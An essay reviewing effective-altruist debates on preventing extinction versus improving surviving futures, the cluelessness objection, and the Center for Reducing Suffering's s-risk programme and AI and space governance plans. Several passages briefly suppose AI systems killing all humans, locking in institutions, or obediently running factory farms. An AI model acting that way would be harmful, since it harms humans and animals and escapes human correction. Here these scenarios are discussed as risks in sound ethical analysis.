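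MacAskill argued in the symposium that work on improving the surviving future is neglected enough to make up for its low tractability. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million when setting safety spending. At that rate, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans is worth more than $1 trillion to them. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thinks concern about extinction will grow as the dangers become clearer, while few people will ever care how a distant civilization uses its resources. Tremlett objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions. MacAskill's more convincing argument is that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens had also seemed almost hopeless ten years earlier, but research and new organisations had since made it practical.

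The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that extinction is permanent, whereas changes to values and institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, partly because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. If MacAskill is right, that strengthens Oswald-Drummond's case, which depends on present work having lasting effects.

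Part of the disagreement came from the definition of extinction. The debate's definition of humanity's descendants covered any intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and survived, that might not count as extinction. One participant, finm, put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century, which limits how much good anyone can do by reducing it. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that without a global ban, AI was about 90% likely to wipe out all life on Earth this century, and that the AI would have no moral value. These estimates differ enough that people with the same ethical views could vote differently.

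Others thought the choice was artificial. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that much work affects both goals, and jackva wrote in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably serve one goal more than the other. In a comment under Tremlett's announcement of the debate week, Dan Keys compared the overlap to avoiding a serious car crash, which could kill you or leave you much worse off. An unnamed contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* accepted that some activities mainly improve the future, but thought projects with mixed purposes had more leverage.

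Work to reduce extinction risk can appeal even to a pessimist if it also makes the surviving world slightly safer. In the first row of the table, cutting extinction risk by one point loses 0.1. If the same project also moves a tenth of a point of surviving futures from very bad to good, it gains about 0.3 overall. But there is still some choice to make between the two goals, because a stockpile of vaccines, for example, would do little for digital minds that suffer in a secure and prosperous civilization.

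### Possibilities nobody has thought of

These comparisons assume that we can judge the overall effects of our actions well enough to rank them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't. Nobody has thought of many of the futures that matter, so we can't assign them probabilities, just as somebody assessing the steam engine in 1800 could not have assigned one to nuclear war.

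Suppose effects nobody has thought of could add anything from −5 to +5 to the value of each project in the last row of the table, and we have no good reason to prefer any number in that range. Cutting extinction risk could then be worth anything from −4.15 to +5.85, and improving surviving futures anything from −1 to +9. DiGiovanni thinks our intuitions are not precise enough to narrow such ranges. We should therefore suspend judgement about which strategy is better for the world as a whole, so neither priority has an impartial justification. The same reasoning undermines DiGiovanni's earlier guess that helpful efforts will outnumber harmful ones by at most ten to one.

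*Cluelessness* later divided the argument into three premises so that critics could say which one they rejected. One weakness of the argument is that people sometimes have good grounds for a best guess, even though they never know all the effects of what they do. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this problem and holds that predictions about the impartial good lack such grounds, but it is unclear exactly where to draw the line. In the debate week thread, David Mathers wrote, "I genuinely have no idea," and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

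If DiGiovanni is right, in practice this objection weakens the case for preventing extinction less than it weakens Oswald-Drummond's fourth step, that effort now should go into preventing the worst futures. People have other reasons to prevent a pandemic that could kill everyone, including their own survival and their families'. Someone trying to prevent suffering millions of years from now has few reasons besides the impartial case.

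## How the argument compares with Baumann, Vinding and the Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) bases its whole programme on the impartial case for preventing suffering in the distant future. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to its EA Forum entry. Oswald-Drummond once worked at CRS but was no longer listed on its team page in November 2025. Their post does not mention CRS.

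Baumann is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where Oswald-Drummond went next, and Tomasik advises both CLR and CRS, according to the charities' team pages. Tomasik was also one of the three CLR Fund managers who gave Oswald-Drummond a $7,000 career grant in December 2021, citing a "strong commitment to CLR's mission". Oswald-Drummond may therefore hold stronger views than they defended in the post.

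The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and Oswald-Drummond agree that we can't leave the prevention of terrible futures to whoever ends up living in them. Vinding reached the same conclusion through doubts about the long reflection. But in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Oswald-Drummond wants "some resources" for prevention, whereas CRS makes it the main priority for the long-term future. On its *About us* page, CRS argues that suffering matters equally whoever feels it and whenever they feel it, that the long-term future contains most sentient beings in expectation, and that s-risks are so large and severe that working on them should reduce the most suffering. CRS's *Strategic Plan* lists reducing suffering as its primary goal.

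### Baumann and the risk factors

Effective altruists usually compare problems by how much is at stake (scale), how few people are working on them (neglect) and how much extra work would achieve (tractability). S-risks do well on scale almost by definition. The worry is that a tiny chance of a vast harm could then justify anything. *Non-Negligible*, a post on the blog of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), discusses Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay an infinite sum tomorrow. Any chance that the stranger is honest seems to make paying worthwhile, yet paying looks irrational. CRS answers that the chance of an s-risk isn't negligible, though nobody has a reliable figure for it.

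Baumann wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) mainly for longtermist effective altruists, partly because he thought they somewhat neglected s-risks and had no single, comprehensive introduction to them. CRS has the equivalent of about three full-time staff. Early progress may be easy in a field this small, or the field may be small because progress is hard.

Tractability is the weak point, and Baumann responds by targeting the conditions that make s-risks likely instead of particular disasters. Teo Ajantaival's 2025 essay for CRS, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, draws on two of Baumann's earlier pieces. In 2018 Baumann sorted s-risks by cause into by-products of large projects, deliberate harm by powerful beings, and natural processes that involve no moral agent. It's hard to know which of these to fear most. In 2019 he compared the problem to medicine, where a doctor can recommend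 exercise and a decent diet without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get.

Ajantaival's own list of risk factors includes the following:

- narrow moral concern, such as neglect of animals or future generations
- a lack of coordinated effort against harmful trends
- strong incentives to ignore harm or push it onto others
- sadism and vengefulness, especially among powerful people
- polarisation, fanaticism and escalating conflict
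- technology that increases the scale and severity of suffering

People can observe most of these risk factors today, which partly answers the objection that nobody can influence events a million years away. But the comparison with medicine makes the method seem better supported than it is, because doctors learned which habits are dangerous by observing very large numbers of patients fall ill, and nobody has observed a civilization produce an s-risk.

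Ajantaival expects the factors to make one another worse, so that the greatest danger lies in worlds where several coincide. Ajantaival concludes that we should keep all of them at fairly safe levels rather than try to eliminate any one. This doesn't quite follow without a separate assumption, that progress on a single factor gets harder as it goes on. Suppose the danger is the product of three factors, each now at 10, for a total of 1,000. Lowering each by 2 brings the total down to 512. If the same effort could lower a single factor by 6, the total would be 400, which is better. If it could lower that factor by only 4, the total would be 600, and spreading the effort would be better. Progress plausibly does get harder with factors like cruelty and polarisation, which nobody expects to abolish.

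### Why extreme suffering might come first

Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) provides the moral part of the Center for Reducing Suffering's case. One of its arguments, which the Center repeats in a later essay, starts from the Golden Rule that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. A person in agony would want others to set aside almost everything else and help. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore treat other people's agony as being as urgent as their own.

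This is a good argument for urgency but a weaker one for the claim that nothing else could matter as much, since a person about to lose fifty happy years would also want others to put almost everything else aside. The rule also has to be extended to beings who don't exist yet, although a future victim would presumably have wanted prevention even more than rescue. In 2022, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen set out an argument for the stronger claim that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can make up for it, and explored ways of rejecting that argument.

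CRS draws on psychological research as well as philosophers. Another post on its site, *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, appeals to a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues, who examined in several sub-studies how people judge the value of different populations of happy and unhappy individuals. People generally showed what the post calls a weak asymmetry, giving misery somewhat more weight than happiness even when the researchers described the two as equally intense.

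A weak asymmetry doesn't change priorities much by itself. In the optimistic example from the previous section, counting suffering one and a half times as much lowers the gain from halving extinction risk from 8.5 to 8.3, and raises the gain from halving the risk of a very bad future from 2.0 to 2.8. Preventing the very bad future would take priority only if suffering counted more than four times as much. In a gloomier example, with a 20% chance of a future worth −300, the same weighting changes the value of survival from +10 to −20. So the survey finding matters most to people who already think the good and bad futures nearly balance.

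The post also appeals to "asymmetric scope sensitivity". If people's judgements respond more strongly to the number of miserable beings than to the number of happy ones, suffering would count for more as populations grow. A future with an astronomical population might then pass the threshold of four.

Natural selection may have skewed all such intuitions, an objection CRS has discussed separately. A deadly injury deprives an animal of more offspring than one successful mating produces, so creatures like us may fear losses more than we value gains, even if the best happiness is as intense as the worst suffering. If so, the survey is poor evidence that suffering really matters more. It would still be decent evidence that the public might support preventing the worst futures, which is useful to anyone trying to prevent them.

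### Chappell's objection

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks views like those of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) are mistaken about the value of good lives. In 2017 he argued from a premise he called Awesome Lives, that it is good in itself for lives of very high quality to come into existence. CRS's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* quotes this premise. More recently, Chappell has urged people not to "valorize" the void. He thinks a utopia is clearly better than an empty universe, and that a moral theory that can't account for this has failed a basic test.

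The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* answers that most suffering-focused views pass the test. Some of them count happiness as a real good but deny that it can make up for extreme suffering. Others give happiness and suffering equal weight but hold that we have a duty to relieve suffering and little or no duty to make happy people happier. People with either view can prefer a utopia to nothing.

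Chappell is really criticising minimalist views, which define well-being as the absence of bad things. Ajantaival and Gloor have both developed versions, drawing on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas. Minimalists suggest that much of what we call pleasure is relief from craving or discomfort, so the best state is a kind of tranquillity. CRS points out that they value the absence of suffering, not emptiness for its own sake, and would consider a joyful world without suffering just as good as an empty one.

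That answers the objection to the word "valorize", but much of the underlying objection remains. Chappell objects that utopia is better than nothing, and a minimalist has to say that the two are equally good.

CRS's other defence is that total utilitarianism, which adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, has worse implications. Besides the Very Repugnant Conclusion, it allows what Ajantaival calls "creating hell to please the blissful". Suppose a million new people live in torment at −100 each, a loss of 100 million. If their existence raises 200 million other people from 99 to a perfect 100, the total still goes up by 100 million, so on this view the world has improved. Most readers will find this appalling. The example is a strong objection to total utilitarianism, but it does little to defend minimalism, because someone can reject the trade and still think utopia better than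 a void, as many of the suffering-focused views in CRS's own reply allow.

CRS's description of the milder views raises a more practical difficulty. People who hold these views would prefer a genuine utopia to a void, but CRS grants that they may well prefer the void if the supposed utopia contained extreme suffering. Any civilization spread over many star systems will probably contain some extreme suffering, so people who agree with Chappell about utopias could still disagree with him about nearly every realistic large future.

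Oswald-Drummond's argument avoids this dispute, because Chappell could accept that some futures are worse than nothing and still hold that the best ones are enormously better.

### Common ground

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has good reason to look for allies, since few people share its ethics. Its stated approach is to reduce s-risks "in cooperative ways", and Ajantaival's essay develops this into a strategy.

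Ajantaival acknowledges that reducing s-risks can conflict with reducing extinction risk, and warns against both overstating and understating how far the two aims agree. The essay borrows a comparison with a lottery in which s-risks are among the possible outcomes. Reducing extinction risk is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks improves the average value of the tickets we already have, whether or not we want more. People who care mainly about s-risks may regard a project that only makes the future longer or larger as risky, because it buys tickets without improving them. Ajantaival proposes concentrating on efforts that improve the future without favouring extinction, which nearly everyone should welcome if all else is equal.

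All else is seldom equal, because money spent on one aim isn't available for the other. Ajantaival therefore recommends protective factors that help with several problems at once. These are mostly the opposites of the risk factors: wider moral concern, norms of cooperation around new technology, better incentives, safeguards against malevolent leaders, and institutions that are better at finding the truth. A war between great powers could kill everyone or leave a vengeful victor in charge, so people worried about either outcome have reason to prevent it.

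Some protective factors also bear directly on Oswald-Drummond's three conditions for stopping a bad future: ability, concern for others, and coordination. One CRS post about common knowledge retells *The Emperor's New Clothes*, in which everybody can see that the emperor is naked but nobody dares to say so until a child does. Something is common knowledge when people know it and also know that everyone else knows it. Without this, many people in a society could privately object to some terrible practice and still do nothing, because each thinks the others approve. Making concern for suffering publicly known in advance would help them act. It would not help in a future controlled by indifferent machines, so it is useful mainly in moderately bad cases.

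Ajantaival also gives psychological reasons for the strategy. Preventing s-risks is abstract and endless, and even perfect work may produce no visible result. A concrete aim, such as getting a particular safeguard adopted, is easier to stay motivated by, share and measure. The danger is that people start pursuing the measure for its own sake. Ajantaival doesn't dwell on a related risk of shared aims, which is that CRS may add little to what others would have done anyway if it works only on things everyone already supports.

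The essay also responds to the doubt that anyone can predict such distant effects. Vinding argues that uncertainty about outcomes doesn't have to mean equal uncertainty about strategies. A chess player can't foresee the end of a game but knows that losing the queen early is usually bad. People in business and politics can likewise judge strategies without foreseeing outcomes. But people learned what works in all three fields from many earlier attempts, and they have no such record for the far future. Vinding's point somewhat supports broad measures such as cooperation, but it doesn't refute DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgement. Ajantaival also urges caution, because increasing s-risks by mistake could be the worst thing a person ever did.

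### CRS's current work

In 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) was concentrating on AI and space. CRS says it is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance, which would increase its full-time staff of about three by a third to two thirds. A working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange (SAGE) starts in January 2027. CRS depends entirely on individual donors, according to its *CRS fundraiser 2025* (2025). In a late 2025 appeal, *Why donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering*, it put its reserves at $75,000 and said it needed at least $150,000 more to cover twelve months.

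*The case for suffering-focused AI governance* explains that CRS wants such researchers to take existing proposals, which usually target threats like cyberattacks, bioweapons or extinction, and ask whether they also reduce suffering and how to change them if not. Many of the resulting measures would be familiar, such as better testing of AI systems, limits on their use and international agreements. The additions would mostly concern animals, future beings and AI systems that might themselves suffer, all of which current policy tends to leave out.

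Research today on which AI systems can suffer could prevent some of the honest mistakes that Oswald-Drummond's post leaves out, or at least help people notice them sooner.

CRS disagrees with much extinction-focused work about what counts as success with AI. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and CRS's David Veldran (2026) warn that an AI system could faithfully follow human values and still cause immense suffering, because those values have blind spots. They fear that such a system would preserve present-day attitudes and perhaps lock them in. Factory farming makes this fear credible, since an obedient AI could run the farms more efficiently. DiGiovanni similarly thinks that making AI do what people intend is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. Oswald-Drummond's comments about AI focus more on systems that are indifferent to human values.

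The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should suffering reducers focus on AI* proposes taking AI seriously "without letting it dominate" the organization's agenda, and suggests that building a field of researchers may be useful however the technology develops.

Space is the other area where early work could matter a great deal. CRS has published a list of open research questions on it and launched an essay contest about space expansion and future suffering. If governments agreed before any settlers left on how settlers may treat the minds they create, that would be a clear example of the prevention Oswald-Drummond asks for. But settlers would have to keep following the rules many light years from anyone able to enforce them. CRS hopes to hire someone to study problems like this.
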